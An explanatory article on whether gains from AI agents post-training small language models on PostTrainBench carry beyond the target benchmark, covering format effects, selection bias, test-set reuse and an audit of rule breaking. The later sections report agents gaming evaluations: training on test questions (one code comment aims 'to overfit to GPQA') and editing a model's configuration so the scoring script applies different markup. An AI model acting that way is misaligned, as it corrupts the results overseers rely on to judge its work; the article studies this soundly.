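# Does a model post-trained by a stronger AI agent improve beyond the benchmark it was trained for?

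## What it means for a post-training gain to generalise

Post-training turns a base model into a usable assistant or a specialist at some task. A base model is a large language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It has a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than respond to it, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Human engineers have usually designed post-training, but AI agents can now do part of this work on small models without help. They can raise a model's score on a chosen benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) by a wide margin. It is harder to establish whether the improvement extends beyond that benchmark, partly because "the improvement" can refer to several things.

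### Post-training and trainer agents

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, sorts post-training methods into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. In SFT, the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. In RL, the model tries a problem many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the result, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, can be used in more than one of these methods. Its simplest form is SFT on answers that the stronger model wrote.

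The standard post-training recipe in 2022 was SFT, then training a model of human preferences, then RL. According to Lambert, some developers were by 2026 training many separate specialists and then distilling them into one general model. A model that is good at only one task can therefore still be useful for training a general one.

A trainer agent is an AI system that designs and runs such training for a weaker model. It consists of a strong language model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, edit files and search the web in a loop. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes the usual task, in which the agent receives a base model, a target benchmark whose score it must raise, a way to run that benchmark, and limited compute.

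*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the main test of this ability, describes one run in detail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one graphics processor to train Google's Gemma-3-4B, a base model with about four billion parameters, for HumanEval, which asks a model to complete short Python functions from a written description. The agent first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then found a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a supervised fine-tuning script that removed any exercise containing one of about 70 function names from HumanEval. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time after almost six hours. A second attempt, on 20,000 examples, produced a model that solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and a third, with two passes over 30,000 examples, reached 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost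 $4.62 in fees for the agent's model.

### The model, the method and the agent's skill

That 37.3% is one model's result on one test. Asking whether the gain generalises may mean asking whether the trained model also writes better code on other programming tests, and whether it has become worse at anything else. It may mean asking whether the training method works elsewhere, so that the same filtered exercises would help a different base model or one with a hundred times as many parameters. Or it may mean asking whether an agent that can produce this gain could also run a real post-training project. Official pipelines take thousands of processor hours, as Rank and colleagues point out, and aim to produce one model that is good at chat, reasoning, code, many languages and safety.

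Answering yes to one of these questions does little to answer the others. An agent in the same tests brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of function calling, in which a model must turn a request into a correct call to a piece of software. Google's official instruct model scored 67%. Rank and colleagues observe that ten hours of training for BFCL alone make a model more task-specific and less general. The same recipe might still work on every base model of that size, so the method could generalise even if each model it produced was a narrow specialist.

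A training method can also improve one model on many tests without helping other models. For example, an agent might train a small model on a strong model's worked solutions and improve its results on a wide range of tests. The same solutions may not help a larger model that already solves the problems better than the strong model did.

An agent's skill at post-training may be broader or narrower than the gains in the models it produces. An agent may produce narrow specialists because its instructions named a single score, yet be able to balance twenty goals competently if asked. Another may produce a broadly better model because it found an excellent public dataset, then fail on a project where no such dataset exists. Repeated success is also easy to misattribute. On BFCL, an agent's version of a second model, SmolLM3-3B, scored 91%, against 84% for the official version. But agents in these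 tests start without any code or data and build a new pipeline in each run, so the two results are evidence of what agents can do with BFCL and only weak evidence for any one method. Some researchers now train the skill directly. RSI-Dojo provides many post-training tasks, so that records of agents working on them can be used to teach a model to be a better trainer.

### Five reasons for a higher score

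How far a gain carries over depends on what caused it. There are five main causes, and one run can mix all of them.

The easiest gain to make is learning the answer format. A grader that checks for a letter or number in a fixed place gives no marks for a right answer written elsewhere. The four base models in Rank and colleagues' tests average 8.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which random guessing would earn 25%. When the researchers put worked examples into the prompt and dropped the chat markup, the models' average over seven benchmarks rose from 7.5% to 18.1% (the few-shot baseline) without any training. Rank and colleagues expect that going from 7.5% to around 30% will be fairly easy, since plain SFT can teach a model to follow instructions and format its answers. Newer agents may have passed that range. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 36.5% for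 Qwen3-4B, one of the base models, after post-training by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 44.8% for the official instruct model. A gain in format should carry over to any test that requires the same format, but it adds very little for a model that already answers that way.

A model can also learn the narrow type of task that the benchmark contains. The part of BFCL that Rank and colleagues use requires a single function call with exact argument values. Training on thousands of similar exercises teaches a model the usual form of these requests and their common pitfalls. What it learns should carry over to new questions of the same type, but this gives little reason to expect progress on a job that needs twenty calls in the right order. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, describes a corresponding danger in RL, where a model can learn to exploit peculiarities of the tools, the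 grader or the task templates in its training environment. Held-out tasks from the same environment have the same peculiarities, so the model still scores well on them.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Rank and colleagues found that several agents had contaminated their training data. A model trained on such data recalls answers instead of working them out, so the gain should disappear on new questions. A contaminated recipe will still pass a test of whether the method works on other models, because those models can memorise the same answers. Success across many base models is therefore evidence that the method generalises only if the training data are uncontaminated.

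The selection effect requires no learning. An agent that trains several models, tests them and submits the best will tend to submit one that was lucky on the test questions. If the final score comes from the same questions, it will be too high.

The rest of the gain is a broader skill, such as breaking a problem into steps or checking a result before giving it. Most people mean this kind of gain when they say a model has improved. It should help on any task that uses the skill, but we can only find out how far it reaches by measuring it.

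| Cause of the gain | New questions of the same kind | A different benchmark | Same method on a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Stays | Stays if the format is the same | Little left to gain |
| Narrow task type | Stays | Mostly disappears | Likely, with less room to rise |
| Contamination | Disappears | Disappears | Recurs, but means nothing |
| Selection effect | Disappears | Disappears | Recurs if the agent selects again |
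| Broader skill | Stays | Stays where the task needs it | Uncertain |

Testing a model on new questions of the same kind can reveal contamination and selection effects, but it cannot show whether the model gained a broader skill or only habits specific to that format or task type. Telling these apart requires an off-target benchmark, one that played no part in training or in choosing the final model.

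In the HumanEval run, much of the gain probably came from learning the answer format rather than from better coding. Gemma's starting score of zero suggests that the base model was failing on format. With worked examples in the prompt, the four base models averaged 31.5% on HumanEval, not far below the 37.3% that Gemma reached after nine hours, though Gemma's own few-shot score may differ from that average. The agent's filter gave some protection against contamination, but it checked function names, so it would miss a copied problem under a new name.

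### The transfer ratio

A simple way to put a number on carry-over is the transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = gain on an off-target benchmark ÷ gain on the target benchmark,

with both gains in percentage points. Where there is no target benchmark as such, held-out tasks of the kind used in training take its place. Surge AI, for example, reports that a model it trained gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks from its own collection and 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three outside benchmarks. The ratios are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.20. A ratio of zero means that nothing reached the other benchmark, and a negative one means that the model got worse there.

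The transfer ratio is easy to misread because a percentage point represents different amounts of progress on different tests. In Rank and colleagues' figures, the gap between the base model and the official instruct model is about 28 points on GPQA and 84 on BFCL, so a ten-point gain covers more than a third of the gap on GPQA but only about an eighth on BFCL. For this reason alone, a model trained for function calling could have a low transfer ratio on GPQA. When Rank and colleagues average over benchmarks, they weight each one by 1/(instruct score − base score), so a point counts for more where official post-training gained less. One could rescale the numerator and denominator of the transfer ratio in a similar way.

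Ceiling effects also distort this measure. A model that already scores 95% on the off-target benchmark can gain at most five points there, however much it has learned.

The choice of starting point may matter most for base models. Suppose a trained model scores 40% on HumanEval and has gained five points on another test. Measured from the base models' average of 12.8% without worked examples, its HumanEval gain is 27.2 points, and the ratio of off-target gain to target gain is 0.18. Measured from the few-shot baseline of 31.5%, the same model's HumanEval gain is 8.5 points and the ratio is 0.59, if the off-target gain is still five points. A lucky target score also increases the denominator, which makes transfer look worse than it was. A ratio is therefore of little use unless the raw scores before and after training are reported with it.

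### The selection effect in numbers

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited sample of questions and, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues, it needs a standard error like any other estimate. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, independently, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The competition-mathematics test AIME 2025 has 30 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 10%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.1 × 0.9/30) = 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points.

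Now let an agent train ten models that are all exactly this good, with independent errors, and keep the one with the best score. The normal approximation treats each score as a draw from a bell curve around 10%. For K such draws the expected maximum lies κ standard errors above the mean, where κ depends only on K:

expected best score ≈ p + κ × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A table from the University of Washington gives κ = 1.539 for ten draws, so the best of the ten should score about 10 + 1.539 × 5.5 = 18.4%. That is roughly 8 points too high, since no model is better than any other. The normal approximation is a little rough here because scores are skewed when a model averages three right answers out of 30. An exact binomial calculation puts the excess at about 9 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the normal formula gives an excess of about 1.5 points.

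However, models from one run are rarely independent. They share a base model and much of their data, so they tend to get the same questions right. Luck shared by all ten doesn't affect which one scores highest. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 8.4 points to about 6. In the HumanEval run, the agent had two finished models to compare on 150 problems. If they were equally good and independent, the higher score would have been about 2 points too high on average.

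Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, extend the reasoning to candidates that differ in true quality. If s² is the variance of that quality and e² is the variance of the errors the candidates do not share, then on average only the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the other candidates is real. In their experiments, small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, with no change to their weights, and kept a new version if it scored better on a small selection set. With 16 selection questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The sizes of these effects may not hold for trained weights, but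 the same statistics apply to choosing the best-scoring candidate.

Selection also affects what to measure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the winning candidate's score from the expected performance, on fresh data, of whatever candidate the whole search would return if run again. Judging a training method, rather than one lucky result, requires the second measure.

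### Using a test set again and again

A score on held-out test data is trustworthy because the model is independent of those data. If an analyst lists ten models before testing any of them, a known correction accounts for choosing the best one. A trainer agent, however, looks at a score, changes its plan and tests again. This is worse because once an earlier score influences the design of a later model, the later model depends on the test set, even though it has never trained on a test question. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of this problem.

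Dwork and colleagues also show that giving the analyst less feedback limits the damage. If all earlier feedback fits into k bits, the analysis can have taken at most 2^k paths, and the chance of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. In one of their procedures, the analyst learns only that the held-out result agrees with the training result, and sees the held-out result, with noise added, only when the two disagree.

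In older machine-learning competitions, reusing a test set usually did little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions on the data-science platform Kaggle, each with a public test set for repeated use and a private one for the final ranking. It found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top entries. One of the few exceptions had a public test set of only 90 items. Researchers in the 2010s had expected worse, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to a reused test set.

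Replications of well-known benchmarks also found little sign that researchers had merely fitted the test questions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that had been heavily used for nearly a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, which they attributed to slightly harder images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of progress on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. Later models therefore lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost more if researchers had only been fitting the old questions.

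*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) more cleanly separated the effect of reusing a test from the effect of changing the kind of text. Models scored almost the same on new questions about Wikipedia articles, the original source of the reading test SQuAD, as they had on the old ones, so years of reuse had done little harm. On new questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, their scores fell by an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points, while human readers' scores fell by at most 3.

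This history is only partly reassuring about trainer agents. One explanation for it is that competing models resembled one another, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes, and successive models from a single agent probably do too. The other explanation is that the test sets were large. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts the typical machine-learning test set at ten thousand items or more, enough to shrink the best-of-ten excess in the worked example to about half a point, but a 30-question mathematics test is too small to do this.

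## PostTrainBench: what agents gain on the benchmark they are told to raise

Rank and colleagues released PostTrainBench in March 2026 to test whether an agent can carry out post-training from start to finish. Each run pairs one base model with one target benchmark. The agent gets the model, a script that scores models on the benchmark, internet access, and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It gets no starter code, training data, recommended settings or human help. It may use any data and any training method, but it may not train on test questions, alter the scoring script, or start from any model except the one supplied. At the end it submits one trained model, whose score on the target benchmark is the result of the run.

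The four base models come from three developers: Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The number in each name gives the size in billions of parameters. The seven target benchmarks cover a wide range of work:

- GSM8K has arithmetic word problems at primary-school level.
- AIME 2025 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students.
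- HumanEval, used in the run described earlier, tests Python programming.
- BFCL tests function calling, with one call per question.
- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.
- ArenaHard-Writing has creative writing tasks. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, compares each answer with one from Qwen3-1.7B.
- HealthBench-Easy has 245 conversations about health, which GPT-5-mini grades against a list of criteria.

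PostTrainBench combines four models with seven benchmarks, which gives 28 pairs. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each pair and the other agents once, because of the cost. A second AI agent checked the code from each run for forbidden data or a substituted model. A run that failed this check received the untrained model's score. An agent's average score therefore depends on both how well it trained the models and how often it broke the rules.

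An agent's overall score summarises the results of 28 different trained models, each tested on one benchmark. Epoch AI's page on PostTrainBench describes the score as a measure of "broad post-training competence". This is a fair description of the agent, which needs some breadth to raise both a writing score and a mathematics score. But that breadth is the agent's rather than any one trained model's, since each of the seven scores comes from a different model. The agent's skill also depends on its scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI but only 7.7% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, hardly above the untrained models.

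### What an agent does with ten hours

In the HumanEval run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised Gemma-3-4B's score from 0% to 37.3%, and most of its work was ordinary engineering. The agent listed seven tasks, checked the clock and the processor, and searched the web for the data used to train Magicoder, a family of programming models trained on exercises that a language model wrote based on open-source code. It then trained Gemma with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of added ones.

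The agent's first training run timed out with only 38% of its steps complete and, according to the progress bar, nine hours remaining. The full run needed almost fifteen hours and the agent had ten, so it spent more than half its budget on a plan it could have ruled out within minutes. With just under four hours left, it started a smaller second run. The resulting model would not load, because Gemma 3 also accepts images and the scoring software required a configuration file for the image component. The agent copied the missing file from Google's original release. It began its last training run with 48 minutes left and submitted the result.

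That run was better than most of Opus 4.5's HumanEval runs, which averaged 29.3% over the four base models, but its method was typical. Every agent in the March results relied mainly on SFT. Only Anthropic's Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after SFT and mostly with a simple reward for a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in a third of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. Otherwise the agents worked on data and settings. Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task.

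This limits how much new method there is to test on other models. SFT on public data was standard long before agents used it, and it is already known to work on other models. In such a run, the agent contributes a choice of dataset, a filter and a few settings. Those choices might also suit another base model, but PostTrainBench doesn't test this, because the agent starts from scratch for each model.

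Within one hour, agents reached an average of 10 to 12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the time limit. Many agents finished well before the limit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours.

### The scoring script and the final test

The agent can measure its models as often as time allows, so it matters whether its scoring script uses the same questions as the final evaluation. Almost everything Rank and colleagues write indicates that it does. They tell the agent that it can query the benchmark through the script. In their code's documentation, they ask anyone who adds a benchmark to supply one scoring script, which may use a subset of the questions during development and should use all of them for the final evaluation. The paper describes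 no separate set of development questions. The exception is their statement that they score each submitted model on the benchmark's "held-out test set", which would normally mean questions that had no influence on the model.

The HumanEval run fits this reading. Opus 4.5 tested its second and third attempts on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so it used about nine-tenths of the final test to decide which model to submit. The training data excluded the test questions, but the rules allowed the agent to look at them as long as it did not train on them.

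The selection effect therefore applies to these scores, and its size depends on the benchmark. Suppose an agent compares five equally good models whose errors are independent. The best score will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average. For models with a true accuracy of 5% on AIME's 30 problems, that is roughly 4.6 points. Opus 4.6 gained only 3.3 points on AIME, so luck in selection could in principle account for the whole gain. For models with a true accuracy of 25% on HumanEval, the expected excess is 3.9 points, a third of Opus 4.6's gain there. On GPQA's 448 questions it is 2.4 points, against a gain of 17. The gain on BFCL is more than 70 points, which luck could not plausibly explain.

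These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates, because models from one run are rarely independent. The submitted model also answers the questions again in the final evaluation, so if it samples its answers with some randomness, a lucky guess in the agent's own test may not recur. The final score can still benefit from the luck of having trained a model that happens to suit these particular questions.

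AIME scores are unreliable for other reasons too. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), three of whom helped create PostTrainBench, found that scores on mathematical reasoning tests depend heavily on random seeds, prompt formatting and even hardware. A difference of one or two points on AIME is therefore very weak evidence that one agent did better than another.

### How the average is built

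Rank and colleagues combine the seven benchmarks in two steps. They first average an agent's scores on each benchmark over the four base models, and then take a weighted average of the seven results. If Iᵢ is the average score of the official instruct models on benchmark i and Bᵢ is that of the untrained base models, the weight is

wᵢ = [1/(Iᵢ − Bᵢ)] ÷ Σⱼ [1/(Iⱼ − Bⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all seven benchmarks, so that the weights add up to one. The agent's overall score is Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is its own average on benchmark i.

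Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 23.2%. The table compares its scores with the three reference points and shows how much each benchmark contributed to the total.

| Benchmark | Weight | Untrained | Few-shot | Opus 4.6 | Official instruct | Points contributed to Opus 4.6's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 22.7% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 1.1 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 9.0% | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.7 |
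| BFCL | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 5.7 |
| GPQA | 22.5% | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 5.7 |
| GSM8K | 9.4% | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 3.8 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 18.4% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval | 10.6% | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 2.6 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | |

The contributions add up to 23.1, and the missing tenth is due to rounding. BFCL has the smallest weight but contributes about a quarter of the total.

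The formula explains why. An agent's gain on benchmark i is sᵢ − Bᵢ, and multiplying it by the weight gives

wᵢ(sᵢ − Bᵢ) = c × (sᵢ − Bᵢ)/(Iᵢ − Bᵢ),

where c is the same for every benchmark and comes to about 6.2 points. The fraction on the right is the share of the distance between the untrained and official models that the agent has covered. Covering the whole distance on any one benchmark adds 6.2 points to the overall score, however long that distance is. The weights thus make the seven benchmarks equal in this sense, and a small weight merely offsets a large distance.

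Measured this way, Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the distance on BFCL, 61% on GPQA, 31% on GSM8K, 28% on HealthBench-Easy, 20% on HumanEval, 12% on AIME and 9% on ArenaHard-Writing. The mean is about 36%, but only GSM8K is close to it. Of the 15.7 points that Opus 4.6 gained over the untrained models, BFCL accounts for 5.5 and GPQA for 3.8.

The March scores also show how quickly agents were improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%. Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1% in November, and Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2% a few months later. In the conference version of their paper, Rank and colleagues reported 27.9% for the best agent, still below the official models' 51.1%.

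### How much of the gain was format

Opus 4.6's average was three times that of the untrained models but only five points above the few-shot baseline. A base model reaches that baseline without further training, so a score up to that level may reflect only ability the model already had.

On six of the seven benchmarks, the March leader was close to that level or below it. It was ahead by 0.6 points on ArenaHard-Writing and 2.9 on GPQA, roughly level on AIME and HealthBench-Easy, and behind by 4.0 on GSM8K and 6.8 on HumanEval. BFCL supplied the rest. Without BFCL, and with the other weights scaled up to add to one, the few-shot baseline averages 19.4% and Opus 4.6 averages 18.9%. No agent in the March results beats the few-shot baseline on those six benchmarks, though OpenAI's GPT-5.4 draws level with it. (Later editions of the benchmark leave BFCL out.)

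GPQA provides a separate check. The untrained models score 8.5% on it, well below random guessing, which is possible only if most of their answers are in a form the grader can't read. A model that learned to give one letter in the right place, but learned no science, would rise to about 25%. Opus 4.6's models averaged 25.5%, and Rank and colleagues point out that most agents' models stayed below 25%. The average may hide a few models that did better than chance and some that still failed on format, but the 17-point gain as a whole shows no sign of better scientific reasoning. It still contributes 3.8 points to the overall improvement.

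The results on GSM8K suggest that chat markup accounts for much of the base models' low scores. Post-trained models learn special markers that separate the user's words from their own, and Rank and colleagues use these markers in every standard evaluation. A base model may have seen few of them. The standard GSM8K prompt already includes ten worked examples, so the base models' rise from 20.4% to 45.0% in the few-shot comparison probably comes mostly from removing the markers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro exploited this sensitivity to markers. It had trained SmolLM3-3B with different markers from those in the scoring script, then changed the model's configuration so that the script would treat SmolLM3-3B as a Qwen model and apply the matching markers. The agent disclosed the change in its final message. In March 2026 Rank and colleagues repeated runs by several agents that had edited the markers.

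All this suggests that much of the early gain came from format. But the few-shot baseline is only a lower limit on what the base models could already do, and it works much better for some models than others. With worked examples, Qwen3-4B scores 74.4% on GSM8K and 67.7% on HumanEval, while Gemma-3-4B scores 6.0% and 0.5%. The 31.5% average on HumanEval is therefore a poor guide to any one model.

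Few-shot prompting therefore could not have produced the 37.3% in the HumanEval run. *TrainExplorer* reports 0.6% on the full test for Gemma before post-training and 69.5% for Google's official version, so Opus 4.5 closed about half of that gap. Most of the gain is still more likely to come from learning the answer format than from learning to program, because the second attempt raised the score from about zero to 28.7% with a single pass over its short exercises, a tiny amount of text compared with Gemma's pretraining data. The further rise to 37.3% might include some real progress in coding. A second programming test with a different answer format would help settle this.

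The same difficulty affects the best evidence for real learning in the March results. The models trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 55.9% on GSM8K, 11 points above the few-shot baseline, with a standard deviation of only three points between runs. That gain could come from better arithmetic or from better formatting in a single model. If training had only taught Gemma to present its answers properly, and this had raised its score from 6% to 50%, the average over four models would have risen by 11 points with no improvement in the other three. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing each model's score after training with the best score that prompting alone can get from it. Prompting alone gets Qwen3-4B to 67.7% on HumanEval, so an agent must raise it above that before its training can be credited with better programming.

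BFCL is the hardest case to classify. Worked examples hardly helped. Three of the four base models still scored zero, and Gemma scored 6.7%. Training was necessary, and it took many models above 75%. But a model that can solve three-quarters of GSM8K's word problems should be able to copy a number from a request into a function call, so when it scores zero, the obstacle is probably the exact syntax the grader requires. Correct syntax is most of the skill on BFCL, and anyone who wants to connect a model to other software needs it, so the gain is real and useful even if it is narrow.

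### Where agents beat the official models

Rank and colleagues highlight three runs in which an agent's model scored higher than the developer's own release. In the two BFCL runs mentioned earlier, Gemma-3-4B scored 89% after training by GPT-5.1 Codex Max, against 67% for the official release, and an agent's SmolLM3-3B scored 91% against the official 84%. In the third run, on GPQA, an agent's Gemma scored 33% and the official one 31%.

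They call the GPQA result substantial, but the evidence is weak. With 448 questions, each of the two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. It is also the best result from many runs by different agents, some of which would have scored higher by luck.

The Gemma result on BFCL is much stronger. The published BFCL scores for single models are whole percentages, which is consistent with a test of 100 questions. On a test of that size, Gemma's 22-point gap is about four standard errors, while SmolLM3-3B's seven-point gap is only about one and a half. The SmolLM3-3B comparison is still interesting because Hugging Face had post-trained its model for tool use, so developer neglect of the task can't explain the result.

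The 89% is also far from typical of the agent that achieved it. Over the four base models and three repetitions, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on BFCL, with a standard deviation of about 51 points. Part of that spread comes from runs in which the agent trained on the test questions and was given the base model's score as a penalty. Those runs are a reason for some caution about the 89% too, since it stands only because the automated judge did not flag that run. Opus 4.6 was more consistent, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 18 points.

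Rank and colleagues attribute these wins to the agent having a single score to raise, while the developers needed one versatile model. Specialisation lets a small budget beat a large one on a narrow target. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents can already do focused post-training but have not shown that they can produce a versatile assistant.

Models trained by newer agents have also beaten official versions on benchmarks other than function calling. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares results for Qwen3-4B on a later edition of PostTrainBench. Google's Gemini 4 Argon brought the model to 86.3% on HumanEval, against 77.4% for the official version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 brought it to 93.7% on creative writing, against 86.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 brought it to 57.3% on health conversations, against 52.7%. But the agents trained Qwen3-4B separately for each benchmark,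 while the official version achieved all three of its scores with the same weights.

### The missing off-target test

The statement that a model trained only for BFCL becomes "more task-specific and less general" is a reasonable inference from how the agent trained it, not a measured result. Rank and colleagues scored each submitted model only on its target benchmark, and no one appears to have published a test of PostTrainBench's submitted models on any other benchmark, so the transfer ratio for these models is unknown.

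PostTrainBench lists several limitations of its design. Agents optimise for single tasks and do not produce generalist models, ten hours on one processor is unlike real post-training, and the choice of benchmarks may favour some strategies. The automated judge can also produce both false positives and false negatives, and one to three runs per pair are too few to measure the variation well.

"Less general" also depends on the comparison. A Gemma trained only on function calls is almost certainly less general than Google's official model, because it has had no training in most of what the official model can do. Whether it is less general than the untrained Gemma is much less clear, because the untrained model fails nearly every benchmark under standard conditions and so has little measured ability to lose. A model trained on arithmetic problems in chat format might do better on HumanEval merely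 because it has learned to reply when a user asks something. That gain would look like transfer but would again come largely from learning the format. A model trained only on function calls might instead reply to a question about headaches with a function call.

The closest published test, *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), uses a different kind of model, one that handles images, sound and video. It keeps the data for development separate from the data for the final score. In 25 of the 48 combinations of six agents and eight tasks, the trained model was on average worse than the starting model on its own target, and the largest average gain was 0.73 percentage points. Tests in types of media other than the target's also showed losses of ability, so an agent can damage a model's other abilities even when it barely improves the target one. These results don't carry over directly to PostTrainBench,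 where the gains are many times larger and most of the models start from near zero. A transfer ratio would also be meaningless with a target gain below one point.

Research on post-training in general gives further reason to expect losses. *CapTrack* (2026) finds that forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before post-training, affects how the model behaves and carries out tasks as well as which facts it remembers. A test of general knowledge alone would therefore miss part of the damage. A good test of agent-trained models beyond their target benchmark would also have to cover abilities such as following instructions and holding a conversation.

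Testing the trained models on the other benchmarks would be cheap for anyone who has them. One complete set of an agent's runs produces 28 models, and testing each on the six benchmarks it was not trained for would take 168 evaluations. Rank and colleagues ask that a new benchmark take about 15 minutes to run on an H100. At that rate the evaluations would take 42 hours and cost between $105 and $126 at the rental prices they assume, plus the fees for the judge model. Training the 28 models costs up to $840 in processor time alone. To separate transfer from learning the answer format, the comparison would need each base model's scores on the off-target benchmark both with and without examples in the prompt. For example, a Qwen3-4B trained for GSM8K that scored 60% on HumanEval would be far above the base model's score without examples but still below its few-shot score.

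## Test questions in the training data, and how the rules were tightened

Rank and colleagues found that every agent in the PostTrainBench tests showed strong awareness of the rule against training on test questions, but several broke it.

### The audit

When Rank and colleagues extended their tests to more agents, they had an AI judge examine each run's code, training scripts and data. The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer in March 2026, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, received none.

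The 23 flags appear to cover only the agents added in that extension, and Rank and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 Codex Max separately. In its 12 BFCL runs, it trained on the test questions for three of the four base models. The BFCL evaluation questions are stored on the sharing site Hugging Face in a subset named "train", and the agent often failed to notice that they were the test questions. This looks more like carelessness than cheating, but it has the same effect on the score.

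Eight of Opus 4.6's flags came from HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs, three for each base model. None of its flags involved SmolLM3-3B. If each flag belongs to a separate run, the judge flagged eight of the nine HumanEval runs on the other three models.

This changes how to read Opus 4.6's HumanEval average of 24.7%, which is below the few-shot baseline of 31.5%. A flagged run receives the untrained model's score, so two-thirds of the results in that average would be penalties. If the penalty scores averaged 12.8%, as the untrained models do, the other four runs averaged (12 × 24.7 − 8 × 12.8)/4, or about 48%. Even under the least favourable assumption about individual models' untrained scores, those four runs averaged about 36%. Three of them trained SmolLM3-3B, whose few-shot score is 32.4%. Opus 4.6 could apparently raise that model's HumanEval score without the test questions, unless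 the judge missed something.

The audit offers only thin evidence that more capable agents break the rules more often. Rank and colleagues see a correlation because the best agent, Opus 4.6, had the most flags, but it also had three times as many runs as the agents tested only once, and its rate was one flag in seven runs. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke the rules on four benchmarks in 28 runs, which is at least as high a rate, and its average score was only 10.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as capable as Opus 4.6 and had no flags. The audit does support their narrower point that a more capable agent can break the rules in ways that are harder to spot.

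### What each violation could teach a model

The most common violation was training on the test set. The agent MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in the training data. A comment in its code said the aim was "to overfit to GPQA". Memorised answers don't help on other tests, but the trained model may still improve a little on them because the GPQA questions also demonstrate the answer format.

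Contamination by a trainer agent is especially effective because the agent's data come at the end, usually with no later training to dilute them. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes a controlled experiment in which small Qwen and Gemma models were pretrained on a further 25 billion tokens (word fragments). The researchers mixed five copies of test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, into the first 2 billion. Scores jumped, then gradually fell as the clean training continued.

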